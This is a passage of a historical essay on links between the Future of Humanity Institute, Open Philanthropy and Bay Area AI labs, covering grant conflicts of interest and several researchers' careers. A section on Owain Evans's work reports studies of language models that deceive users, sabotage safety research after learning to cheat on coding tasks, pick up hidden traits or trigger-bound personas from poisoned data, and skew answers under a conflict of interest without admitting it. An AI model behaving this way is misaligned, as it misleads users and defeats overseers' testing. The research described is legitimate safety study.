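Neither write-up of the large grants now mentions that Beckstead had worked at FHI. The write-up of the first grant originally did, but Open Philanthropy later deleted the mention. It used to publish relationships between its people and its grantees, but it stopped doing so by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of these disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to disclose such relationships to the people who approved grants.

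A partial copy of the old disclosures survives. That same month, an online researcher, riceissa (2017), published the results of searches in a database of Open Philanthropy's grants. The database covers 202 grants and marks 26 of them as carrying a disclosure, including the 2017 grant to FHI. The small grant for Millett is not marked, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had justified it in the larger write-up.

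For the grant to FHI, riceissa lists three people on Open Philanthropy's side who had disclosed a relationship: Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Carl Shulman. All three had held posts or titles at FHI. The relationships aren't described in the database. A past job is the obvious explanation for Beckstead and Dewey, but friendships are possible too. Beckstead is listed for seven grants in all, more than anyone else. He and Dewey are both listed for one of the others, a grant to George Mason University, Robin Hanson's employer, for research on future AI scenarios.

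The database also shows Shulman on Open Philanthropy's side of a grant made in July 2016, twenty months before he appeared as an adviser in the announcement of his fund. He was an FHI research associate by August 2016, so his ties to the two organisations probably overlapped from that summer.

The grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism is more awkward than the one to FHI, because Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre when he assessed it, whereas FHI was a former employer. Open Philanthropy's write-up names him as the investigator but does not mention that he was a trustee. Readers could learn that only from the Centre's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). A trustee has a legal duty to act in the charity's interests, while a grant investigator should recommend whatever does the most good with the funder's money. Those duties conflict whenever the money might do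 more good elsewhere, however honest the person is.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has stricter rules today. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list close relationships that might overlap with their grantmaking, including those with friends, mentors and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can respond by informing the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The policy also discourages staff from sitting on the boards of grantees. Under these rules, Beckstead would have had to report his years at FHI, and his board seat at the Centre for Effective Altruism would have been hard to defend. The public still might not have learned of either, since the reports are internal.

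### Favouritism and knowledge of a small field

A grant investigator can favour former colleagues without being corrupt. People tend to think well of work that resembles their own, and Beckstead counted it in FHI's favour that its researchers shared the values of effective altruism, as he did. An investigator also knows more about the merits of people he has worked with than about the merits of strangers, so he can write a more convincing case for them without noticing that he has never looked as hard at anyone else. He might not discover his mistake, because the better applicants he overlooked would not get the money to show what they could do.

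Open Philanthropy answered that grant investigators with deep experience in a field will know some of the applicants, and that refusing to fund any of them would mean missing some of its best opportunities. This was a strong argument in 2017. FHI had no close substitute, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, and few people outside FHI had both read its work closely and seen how it operated. An investigator without any ties would probably have come from another field. He would have seen that *Superintelligence* was a success but might not have noticed that Bostrom gave his junior researchers little guidance.

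The disagreement is over whether a funder can use an insider's knowledge without letting the insider shape the decision. To some extent it can. At Open Philanthropy, other people approved the grants after hearing about the relationship, and from 2020 a committee set some of the amounts. But an approver who has to rely on the investigator's account of FHI will struggle to correct a bias in it. Independent reviewers were also hard to find. For a 2016 grant to MIRI, riceissa's database lists six people on Open Philanthropy's side who had disclosed a relationship, including Beckstead, Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI.

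That grant is some evidence against simple favouritism. It was for only $500,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2017) explains that it made the grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. If six relationships were enough to secure generous funding, MIRI should have received more. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years, so the early doubts had either gone or come to matter less. The evidence is still inconclusive, because without those relationships MIRI might have received nothing in 2016.

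Other funders accepted that they would fund people they knew, but reached a different conclusion about publicity. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects in the same field, asked readers to comment on a draft policy in *Request for Feedback*. It expected a significant fraction of its money to go to past contacts and decided that few relationships should block a grant. Partly to compensate, it aimed to disclose relevant relationships whenever it recommended a grant. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* notes that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish their conflict policies, while Open Philanthropy had shared its disclosure policy but not its full rules. Coefficient Giving has since published a summary.

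Privacy is a good reason not to publish friendships or romances, but a poor reason to leave out a past job that the investigator lists on his own website. Readers could easily find that job, but only if they knew to look for it. Open Philanthropy could have added one sentence about FHI to each write-up without harming Beckstead, and readers could then have judged his praise of Bostrom with that in mind.

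The collapse of FTX showed that knowing many people in a small field does not always give someone the information that matters. In the discussion under the resignation statement, people who had left Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018 described how badly they had fallen out with him. Kerry Vaughan, a critic of the movement's leaders, said that concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct had circulated widely among those leaders. Vaughan said he was not accusing the Future Fund team of knowing about any fraud, and one former employee disputed parts of his account. Some people connected to the fund through a few acquaintances distrusted its donor, but their distrust did not stop its staff from building a grant programme with his money.

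### Dewey, Muehlhauser and Snyder-Beattie

Daniel Dewey was one of the two technical AI safety researchers whom FHI hired in 2011 and 2012. He had most likely joined Open Philanthropy by the middle of 2016, since riceissa's database shows his name in grant disclosures from June 2016 but not in those for an AI grant of August 2015. The four grants that carry his name all concerned AI and went to George Mason, MIRI, FHI and a machine learning institute in Montreal. Dewey had a more technical background than Beckstead, having worked on machine safety at FHI, where Beckstead had worked on moral philosophy.

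Luke Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy from MIRI, so he stayed within the Bay Area circle. The database first lists him on the funder's side in August 2015, and he was certainly working there a year later, when he interviewed Shulman. He knew MIRI's staff and donors, and he had run MIRI during its joint planning with FHI in 2012. Hiring him therefore gave Open Philanthropy a connection to Oxford, although he had never held a post there.

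The dates for both men are approximate. The database gives the date of each grant, but Open Philanthropy may have written the disclosure some months later. The database also includes advisers, so someone named in it did not necessarily work in the San Francisco office.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy to work on biological risks. In 2017, while at FHI, he and Piers Millett published a paper on whether spending to prevent human extinction from engineered diseases would be cost-effective. Open Philanthropy had paid for Millett's post, so the connection was already close. An archived Open Philanthropy newsletter from autumn 2025 lists Snyder-Beattie as its programme director for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, but the year he moved is less certain. He was at FHI after Beckstead and Dewey had left, so he would have brought more recent knowledge of the institute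 than either of them.

Besides these four, Open Philanthropy employed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had studied at Oxford, and the researcher Tom Davidson, who later left for an organization in Oxford.

### Whether the broker was a person or an employer

In 2014 Beckstead could reasonably be called a broker. Open Philanthropy was small, and he had just come from FHI. He could tell his new colleagues what Bostrom's group was working on and his old ones what a funder would want to know. But even then he was not the only possible channel. Karnofsky was talking to Yudkowsky directly, *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and any large donor who became interested in AI risk would soon have heard of FHI.

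We can apply a small removal test to the FHI grant of March 2017. Three people at or close to Open Philanthropy had disclosed relationships with FHI: Beckstead, Dewey and Shulman. Dewey and Shulman still connect the two organisations if we remove Beckstead. If we instead remove Open Philanthropy and keep all three people, Beckstead has a board seat in Oxford but no position in the Bay Area circle, Dewey has only his past at FHI, and Shulman has an FHI title and an old job at MIRI. They would still know each other, but none of them would have a current post on both sides, and there would be no grant. The test is crude because three people linked to one grant are far from a full network, and it can't show how much any of them talked to people in Oxford.

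The end of the Future Fund was closer to a real experiment, because only Beckstead's access to money changed. On the morning of 10 November 2022 he knew the same researchers as he had a week earlier, but he could no longer start a project in Oxford or Berkeley by approving it. By contrast, after he left Open Philanthropy in 2021, it still had its money, its committee and colleagues who knew FHI. Most of the influence that came with his contacts depended on his employer.

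Individual judgment still mattered within these limits. A different investigator might have given FHI's weak supervision more weight in 2018 and recommended £4 million, or found a way to pay for research outside the university. FHI had about £1 million a year to spend, so such a choice would have determined how many people it employed. Open Philanthropy made contact between the two circles likely regardless of who worked there, but Beckstead had unusual influence over how much money crossed the Atlantic and what it paid for.

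## Owain Evans: a gradual move from Oxford to Berkeley

Owain Evans joined FHI the year after Nick Beckstead left. Beckstead had moved from Oxford to San Francisco in a single job change, but Evans's move from Oxford to Berkeley took about eight years, and he had ties in both places for much of that time.

According to Evans's *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2020, he started a philosophy doctorate at MIT in 2008 and from 2013 also worked there as a research assistant on probabilistic computing. He gave a talk to Oxford's machine learning group in 2014. In 2015 he finished the doctorate and became a postdoctoral researcher at FHI, where he became a research scientist in 2017. The University of Oxford's *Owain Evans*, an undated staff profile, gives his full title as Alexander Tamas Research Scientist, so his post apparently had the same donor as Stuart Armstrong's fellowship.

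Evans took his first Californian posts in 2019, while keeping his job at FHI. He became a research scientist at Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that later created the AI research assistant Elicit, and a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Ought is outside the Bay Area circle as defined here, so 2019 counts as a year of concurrent appointments only because of the visit to CHAI. His CV marks the FHI and Ought jobs as both current, but it doesn't show how he divided his time between them.

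By early 2023 he had a looser position at both FHI and Ought. When he spoke in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023) on 15 February, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which runs the series, introduced him as a research associate at FHI and a member of Ought's board. Around September 2023 his website listed him as research lead of a new AI safety group in Berkeley and a research associate at Oxford. By then he was describing his full-time work at Oxford as over. Some summaries of his career have him living in Berkeley from 2022, which he could have done while holding the associate title at Oxford.

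FHI closed in April 2024. On a copy of his site from about August 2024, Evans mentions Oxford only as a former employer and adds an affiliation with CHAI. A year later he called himself director of Truthful AI, the name his Berkeley group had taken.

| Date | Oxford | San Francisco and Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Postdoctoral researcher, FHI | None |
| From 2017 | Research scientist, FHI | From 2019, research scientist at Ought; in 2019, visiting scholar at CHAI |
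| February 2023 | Research associate, FHI | Board member, Ought |
| About September 2023 | Research associate | Leader of a new research group; board member, Ought |
| About August 2024 | None | Leader of the group; affiliate of CHAI; board member, Ought |
| Autumn 2025 | None | Director of Truthful AI; affiliate of CHAI; board member, Ought |

### From human preferences to language models

Evans first worked on how a computer could learn what people want from what they do. This matters for safety because an AI that learns its goals this way might treat people's mistakes as their wishes.

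Suppose a program assigns equal probability to a woman preferring noodles or pizza, then records her walking past a noodle bar to a pizzeria. If she knows both places, a pizza lover might do this nine times in ten and a noodle lover one time in ten, so the program should raise the probability that she prefers pizza to 90%. But if the noodle bar opened yesterday and she hasn't heard of it, she would go to the pizzeria whatever her taste, and the probability should stay at 50%. A program that assumes she knows everything would wrongly raise it to 90% in this case too.

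His dissertation was on methods of this kind, which statisticians call Bayesian. In 2016 he published *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, a Stanford researcher. Ignorant agents are people who lack information, like the woman above, and inconsistent agents are people who plan one thing and do another, like a dieter who buys a cake on the way home.

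Evans also came to Ought through Stuhlmüller. The Future of Life Institute gave the two men $227,000 for work on inferring human values from 2015 to 2018, and another $225,000 for work on "factored cognition" from 2018 to 2021. Factored cognition means splitting a hard problem into pieces small enough for someone to solve without seeing the whole. If it works, people could check an AI's answer to a question that none of them could answer alone. By the time Evans took a job at Ought, he had been working with Stuhlmüller for about four years, and American grants had supported their work while he was in Oxford.

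In 2021 he turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots. He wrote *TruthfulQA* with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton. *TruthfulQA* tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Evans writes on his website that models such as GPT-3 failed by repeating the misconceptions, and that larger models did worse.

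The result was surprising because larger models usually did better on other tests. It makes sense because these models had learned to predict text written by people, and a better predictor of human text will also be better at predicting human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so its results describe only the models of that time. Researchers evidently still had a use for the test, since Evans posted an improved multiple-choice version in January 2025.

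*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) discussed how to develop and govern AI that does not lie. Six of its eight authors gave FHI as their affiliation. Adam Bales was at GPI, and William Saunders, who had already worked with Evans in 2017, was at OpenAI. Papers listing FHI, GPI and a Californian laboratory together are rare. Avital Balwit, one of the six at FHI, later worked with Beckstead at the Future Fund.

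In *Truthful and honest AI*, an undated call for research, Evans distinguishes two words that people often use interchangeably. A truthful system avoids saying false things, while an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A model that has absorbed a misconception and repeats it would be honest but not truthful. *TruthfulQA* measured truthfulness, but much of his later work concerns honesty, which is harder to test because testers must find out what the model believes.

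Evans made the largest change in his research while he was at FHI, well before he led a group in Berkeley. The group's name came from the Oxford paper.

### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

The group became widely known for a result that Evans posted on 25 February 2025. Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, by giving it a small amount of further training. In each training example, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote bad code, as the researchers expected, but it also deceived people, gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes praised the Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment.

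Evans explained the controls in a summer 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces a podcast (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*). When the team replaced the flawed code with correct code, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. So the misalignment seems to come from deceiving the user rather than from the faulty code itself. Weaker models were much less affected by this dataset, and Evans suggests that they may not have understood why the behaviour was bad.

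The effect was also partial, in that a fine-tuned model could answer the same question well one time and maliciously the next. Evans thinks the exact rate of malicious answers matters little for safety, since nobody would accept an assistant that sabotages their work even 5% of the time, but it matters for understanding what the training did.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model could become misaligned in something close to their normal training. They gave it coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and as it learned to cheat, it became misaligned more broadly. When they had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. This answers much of the objection that no company would train a model on secretly flawed code, though the test required a company with its own training system.

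Evans says nobody has a full explanation, but he finds it plausible that training changes the character the model plays. An assistant that is malicious about code and kind about everything else would be very odd, and few such characters appear in the text that models learn from. A generally malicious character fits the examples just as well and is more probable to start with. His doctorate relied on the same type of reasoning, although he doesn't draw the comparison himself. It used a program that inferred what a person was like from a few actions, much as the model here seems to infer what its own character is like from a few examples.

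Later in 2025, the group and collaborators at Anthropic published a stranger result, called subliminal learning. The researchers gave one model a preference for owls and had it continue about 10,000 sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be associated with owls, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls, about 60% of the time according to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview.

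The transfer worked well only when both models came from the same original model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass the preference on to one of Meta's Llama models. If the sequences had contained a hidden reference to owls, Llama would probably have picked it up too, since companies train their models on similar text. Evans's best guess is that liking owls and choosing numbers are linked inside the network, so that learning to copy the numbers also shifts the preference. This is a practical worry because developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and they could not detect a trait of this sort by reading that output.

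In a related experiment the group trained a model on 90 harmless facts that were true of Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. None of them identifies him on its own, and the researchers left out politics. The model nevertheless began to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, and about 70 facts were enough to cause this. When the team mixed the facts into ordinary mathematics training, at 3% of the total, the model behaved normally unless a question had the same formatting as the Hitler examples. Evans admits that the set-up was contrived and that it isn't clear how often anything like this would happen by accident.

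The group's 2026 papers follow from these results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies: mixing the bad examples with many good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. All three made the model look safe under standard tests, but it could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data. In one case the researchers trained a model on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A tester would be unlikely to ask about ships, so the remedies can hide the problem from testers.

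*Value Leakage* (2026) involves no special training. The researchers asked commercial models how likely it was that the AI bubble would burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than when the investment was in OpenAI. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the models sometimes noted a conflict of interest in their reasoning but did not admit that they would skew the answer. The models fail a standard of honesty that comes partly from *Truthful AI*, which *Value Leakage* cites for it. Evans and his colleagues had worked out that idea in Oxford five years before the group in Berkeley tested models against it.

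### William Saunders, Girish Sastry and the other mentees

Saunders and Girish Sastry worked with Evans in 2017, when Evans was at FHI. The three wrote *Trial without Error* with Stuhlmüller. The paper describes how a person could step in to prevent a program's worst mistakes while it learns by trial and error, and tests the idea on Atari games.

Saunders kept working with Evans for several years. He co-wrote an FHI technical report with Evans and Stuhlmüller in 2019, and in January 2020 he was first author of an Ought report on whether people can evaluate an argument one step at a time. By October 2021 he was at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment, and by autumn 2025 he had moved to Anthropic. Sastry joined OpenAI's policy team and had left by autumn 2025 to work independently. These last details come from a table on Evans's website that lists the year he worked with each mentee and the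 mentee's current job. The table doesn't date later moves, and a copy from about August 2024, which lists both men at OpenAI, may already have been out of date.

Both of them went from a project with an FHI researcher to a laboratory in San Francisco, and Saunders also worked with Ought in between. There is no record that Evans recommended or introduced them to OpenAI. They could have been hired without his help, because OpenAI was looking for people who could do safety research, few such people existed, and a published paper on safe learning would have helped their applications wherever they had written it.

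The full table, which listed 39 mentees in autumn 2025, allows a rough comparison between earlier and later ones. Eight were then working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and three more had previously worked at one of them. Of the 12 people Evans mentored between 2016 and 2018, when he was at FHI, three (25%) went on to work at one of the two companies, compared with eight of the 27 (30%) since 2021. Both companies grew enormously in between, so one would expect a bigger rise if being in Berkeley had turned his group into a recruiting ground for them. However, three of the recent mentees were still on a fellowship and had not yet taken their next job. The table also includes only people Evans chose to list, and "mentee" might mean anything from a long-term collaborator to someone who did a summer project.

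Some of the movement was back to Britain. Of the 39 people Evans has mentored since 2021, three were at the British government's AI Security Institute in autumn 2025, one was at University College London and one was at Cambridge. None was at Oxford, where FHI had closed.

### How MATS and the Astra Fellowship bring people to Berkeley

Junior researchers once reached Evans through FHI, but many now reach him through two fellowships. One is MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In 2024 Evans invited people who wanted to join his team to contact him directly, and said he also mentored researchers through MATS, which provided full funding and office space in Berkeley. MATS's *Truthful AI*, the description of his project for applicants, offers one to two hours of individual supervision a week and places the work in the Bay Area. It also states a strong preference for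 Berkeley and indifference about London, so fellows had a reason to go to California even though the programme had a British option.

By autumn 2025 Evans was directing people who wanted to join his team to the Astra Fellowship. It provided six months of funding, arranged visas for people from outside the United States and put fellows in his group's offices at Constellation, a Berkeley centre where several AI safety organisations work. Evans expected to give some of the fellows permanent jobs. According to his MATS profile, he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and similar programmes.

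Betley had been a software developer for more than ten years when he switched to AI safety in 2023. He took a training course called ARENA and then the Astra Fellowship, joined Truthful AI, and by February 2025 was already first author of the paper on emergent misalignment. Fellows in these programmes can lead major projects, not just assist with them. Adam Karvonen, one of the MATS fellows, led the group's 2025 project on training a language model to describe in words what is going on inside another model.

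Daniel Filan, one of Evans's earliest mentees, worked with him in 2016. Filan then did a doctorate at CHAI and became a senior research manager at MATS, the programme that supplies Evans with new mentees. He also interviewed Evans for his podcast in June 2025.

The fellowships don't depend on Evans, however. Dewi Gould finished a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in 2024 and started an Astra Fellowship at Constellation in Berkeley in January 2026, but he works with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, rather than with Evans. He applied to an openly advertised programme, whereas in 2016 someone in his position would have had to know or find a person like Evans to make the same move.

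### Why Evans moved

Evans doesn't explain the move on his CV or website, so any account of his reasons has to rely on the timing and on what he did afterwards.

Access to AI models is a weaker reason for the move than it sounds. For a 2024 study of whether models can introspect, Evans's team trained two models to predict how one of them would answer questions, such as whether it would continue a list of random numbers with an odd or an even number. A model that can introspect should predict its own answers better than the other model can. Evans told Filan that all the experiments in the final paper had cost perhaps $50,000, though he wasn't sure. The team used GPT-4, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee, and Llama 3, which anyone could download. They could have run the same experiments in Oxford with the same budget. Moving near the laboratories hasn't given him access to their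 systems either. He said in 2026 that his team still lacked the tools that companies use for the final stages of training, which made some experiments harder.

Proximity may have helped him work with people who do have those tools. Truthful AI has written papers with Anthropic staff, and Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who co-wrote the subliminal learning paper, had joined the company by autumn 2025. But collaboration across the Atlantic was clearly possible, since Evans had co-written *TruthfulQA* with Hilton, whose affiliation he later gave as OpenAI, and *Truthful AI* with Saunders while his own post was still at FHI.

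Evans didn't have to move for money either. He had received grants from the Future of Life Institute in Oxford since 2015. Raising more became difficult in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and this freeze explains his move better than funding in general does. He had already joined Ought and visited CHAI in 2019, so the freeze can't explain why he began to move, but it could well explain why he finished, because he wanted to lead a team and FHI couldn't hire.

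But the freeze gave him a reason to leave FHI, not Oxford. He could have tried to leave the university and set up on his own, as FHI's governance researchers did in 2021. Berkeley had a steady supply of junior researchers whom someone else had selected and paid for, and an office to put them in, which Oxford mostly lacked. That would have mattered to him, since when the University of Oxford once asked him what made it a good place to work on AI, he named its "large and diverse group of students and faculty". Oxford's nearest equivalent to MATS was FHI's programme for young researchers, but FHI was running out of staff.

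## Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and the FHI staff who joined AI laboratories

Evans has stayed outside the AI companies, although two of his early collaborators, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, joined OpenAI. Jan Leike worked at FHI alongside Evans in 2016 and has since led alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had learned most of his skills in Australia before he reached Oxford. Other people from FHI entered the companies through research on governance, a field that FHI had helped to create.

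### Leike's six months at FHI

Leike became interested in AGI in about 2012, while taking a master's degree in computer science. He recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that he came across AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, while reading about AGI online. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, weights each one and picks the action with the best expected result. No real machine could do this, because there are infinitely many programs. But people can prove things about the model, and in 2012 nobody knew what a real AGI would look like.

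Leike finished a doctorate with Hutter at the Australian National University in 2016. He showed that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition. Before he had a post in Oxford, he also worked with MIRI, in Berkeley, on how AIXI agents could predict each other. AIXI assumes that some program could produce everything in its surroundings, but no program can reproduce AIXI itself, so two AIXI agents would each be wrong about the other. Leike and his collaborators found a variant that can learn to predict agents of its own kind.

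Leike's postdoc at FHI probably ran from the middle of 2016 to about the end of that year. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that it lasted about six months. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016), which first appeared in September 2016, listed FHI as his only affiliation that November. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, introduced him as having spent four years at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in early 2021, so he would have started at DeepMind around the beginning of 2017.

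*Exploration Potential*, an example of his work there, proposes a measure of how much a learning program still has to find out about its surroundings, counting only knowledge that could affect the reward. Leike's example has three slot machines that pay 0.6, 0.5 and −1 on average. A program that explores only to gain information will keep testing the third machine even though it is obviously bad, while one that uses his measure concentrates on the first two, because it may not yet have identified the better one. The paper consists mostly of definitions and proofs, with a few small simulations.

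Leike had gone to FHI to concentrate on theory, as he had in his doctorate. He left because he had come to think that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. In 2019 he said that two DeepMind programs had persuaded him: DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Both used neural networks that learn by trial and error. There was very little theory about such systems, but researchers could run experiments on them straight away. DeepMind was a London company, and the results that persuaded him were probably public before he reached Oxford, since AlphaGo won its match in March 2016.

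Leike kept ties to FHI after he left. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him in an FHI seminar room on 20 January 2018, discussing AI safety with Ben Garfinkel and four others. Two months later he still had the title of research associate, and he said that DeepMind's safety team collaborated with FHI. For at least a year after leaving, he worked at DeepMind while holding an active title at FHI. This was not a concurrent appointment in the Oxford and Bay Area circles, because DeepMind belongs to neither.

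Leike took his first job in the Bay Area circle four years after he left FHI, becoming head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, according to Wiblin. In the summer of 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, took charge of its new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. An archived copy of his homepage from March 2025 describes him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and MATS's *Jan Leike* listed the same post in December 2025, the latest date for which it is confirmed. The homepage lists DeepMind, OpenAI and his doctorate, but not FHI.

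### Learning from human preferences

At DeepMind, Leike co-wrote the paper for which he is best known, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It describes a way to train programs to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. One neural network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to score behaviour, while a second learned by trial and error to earn high scores. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predictor puts the probability that a person prefers the first at e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit people's choices. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as if programmers had given them the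 true scoring rule, and one robot learned to do a series of backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Atari games were harder, and on some of them the method never matched training on the true score. People had to keep giving feedback during training, because otherwise the program exploited the predictor's mistakes. In Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Companies later used the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

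### How much credit Oxford can take

Ough counts this work among FHI's achievements. He writes that FHI researchers were among the first to do empirical work on alignment, and that Leike helped to create the method "after a period at FHI". The order of events is right, but it doesn't show that Leike's time at FHI contributed to the method.

The best evidence that it did is *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which Leike wrote there with Evans and which was first presented at a workshop in 2016. The paper is about a program that loses points each time it looks at its reward. The penalty represents the time of a person who has to judge what the program did. Suppose a player has 10,000 rounds on two slot machines, one of which gives 0.7 points a round on average and the other 0.5, and loses 2 points for each look at a result. A hundred looks take away 200 points.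 If they show the player which machine is better, that knowledge is worth 0.2 points in each of the remaining 9,900 rounds, or 1,980 points. With five rounds left, the same knowledge is worth only 1 point, less than the penalty for a single look. The best strategy is therefore to look for a while and then stop for good, and the hard part is deciding when to stop. Krueger and colleagues tested several rules of thumb and preferred one that worked well across different penalties, although it never quite beat the others.

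Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with a real system in their 2017 paper. They estimated that 5,000 human judgments for one Atari game would take about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, more than the $25 they spent on computing. To avoid wasting people's time, they trained several reward predictors and showed people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. They wrote that the program would ideally estimate how much each question was worth, and they cited the FHI paper as one of two places to start, though they hadn't used that work themselves. In March 2018, Leike was still asking how much feedback a system needs and when it should ask for more.

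The other links to Oxford are weaker. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of three sources for the concern that an AI system's goals might not match people's, and they thank Evans for reading a draft.

Most of the method came from outside FHI. Paul Christiano, the first author, worked at OpenAI, as did two of the other five authors. According to the paper, its algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and its way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Its contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. FHI was a poor place to do that in 2016 because it had few people with machine learning experience, and Leike had gone there to do something else.

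Leike could also have reached DeepMind without Oxford. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders and a co-author of the 2017 paper, had written his own doctorate under Hutter. When Leike applied, the safety team was so small that all three founders interviewed him. As a recent student of Hutter's who wanted to work on AI safety, Leike would have interested Legg even without his six months at FHI. Oxford gave Leike colleagues, a first paper on the cost of human feedback and a title he kept for at least a year, but probably not much more.

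Leike's later moves owe more to the 2017 collaboration between DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, which introduced him to people at OpenAI. In 2018 he said he wanted the two companies to work more closely together, and in 2021 he joined OpenAI. By then, two of his OpenAI co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had left to help found Anthropic, which he joined in 2024.

### The Governance of AI Program

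FHI started its Governance of AI Program in 2017 because its researchers had concluded that solving the technical problem might not be enough, since someone who knew how to build a safe system could still skip the precautions to beat a rival. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, came to Oxford to run the programme. Sandberg writes that the field had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI" once Dafoe's first research agenda for the programme appeared in 2018.

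The early work included Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI capabilities, which corrected several common beliefs about competition with the United States. Other researchers looked for lessons in governments' attempts to control nuclear weapons. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, led a 2020 paper on a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to share its profits widely if they became enormous. Jade Leung, Garfinkel and Dafoe were among his co-authors.

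In 2021 the programme left the university and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucratic restrictions. He took FHI's side in its dispute with the faculty, but the timing supports his account. The programme could not have replaced the people it was losing under the faculty's hiring freeze, and companies and governments were starting to recruit in the field. Dafoe, the founding director, left for DeepMind the same year, and Garfinkel took over.

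### Where the governance researchers went

The programme was one of several ways into FHI's governance work. Miles Brundage, for instance, was in contact with FHI before he worked there and before the programme existed. Müller and Bostrom thank him, Carl Shulman and Daniel Dewey for detailed comments on drafts of their 2016 survey of experts, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Brundage was a doctoral student at Arizona State University at the time. He became a research fellow at FHI in 2016 and moved to OpenAI in 2018, where he later headed policy research. He left in October 2024, saying that he wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry, and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

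Leung was at FHI when the programme launched, and did her doctorate at Oxford on who will govern AI. In 2021 she co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, with Toby Ord and others. She then led governance work at OpenAI, and by early 2024 had moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. O'Keefe joined OpenAI in about 2020 and left in 2024 for the Institute for Law & AI, a research nonprofit.

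Helen Toner was an analyst at Open Philanthropy in San Francisco, then spent most of 2018 in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of the programme in Oxford. In January 2019 she joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington founded with money from Open Philanthropy. She also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

Most of the years in the table are approximate. The last column gives the latest known post for each of the six people, which may have changed by October 2026.

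| Person | Tie to FHI | Next post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Postdoc, 2016; associate until at least March 2018 | DeepMind, London, about 2017 | Anthropic, San Francisco (December 2025) |
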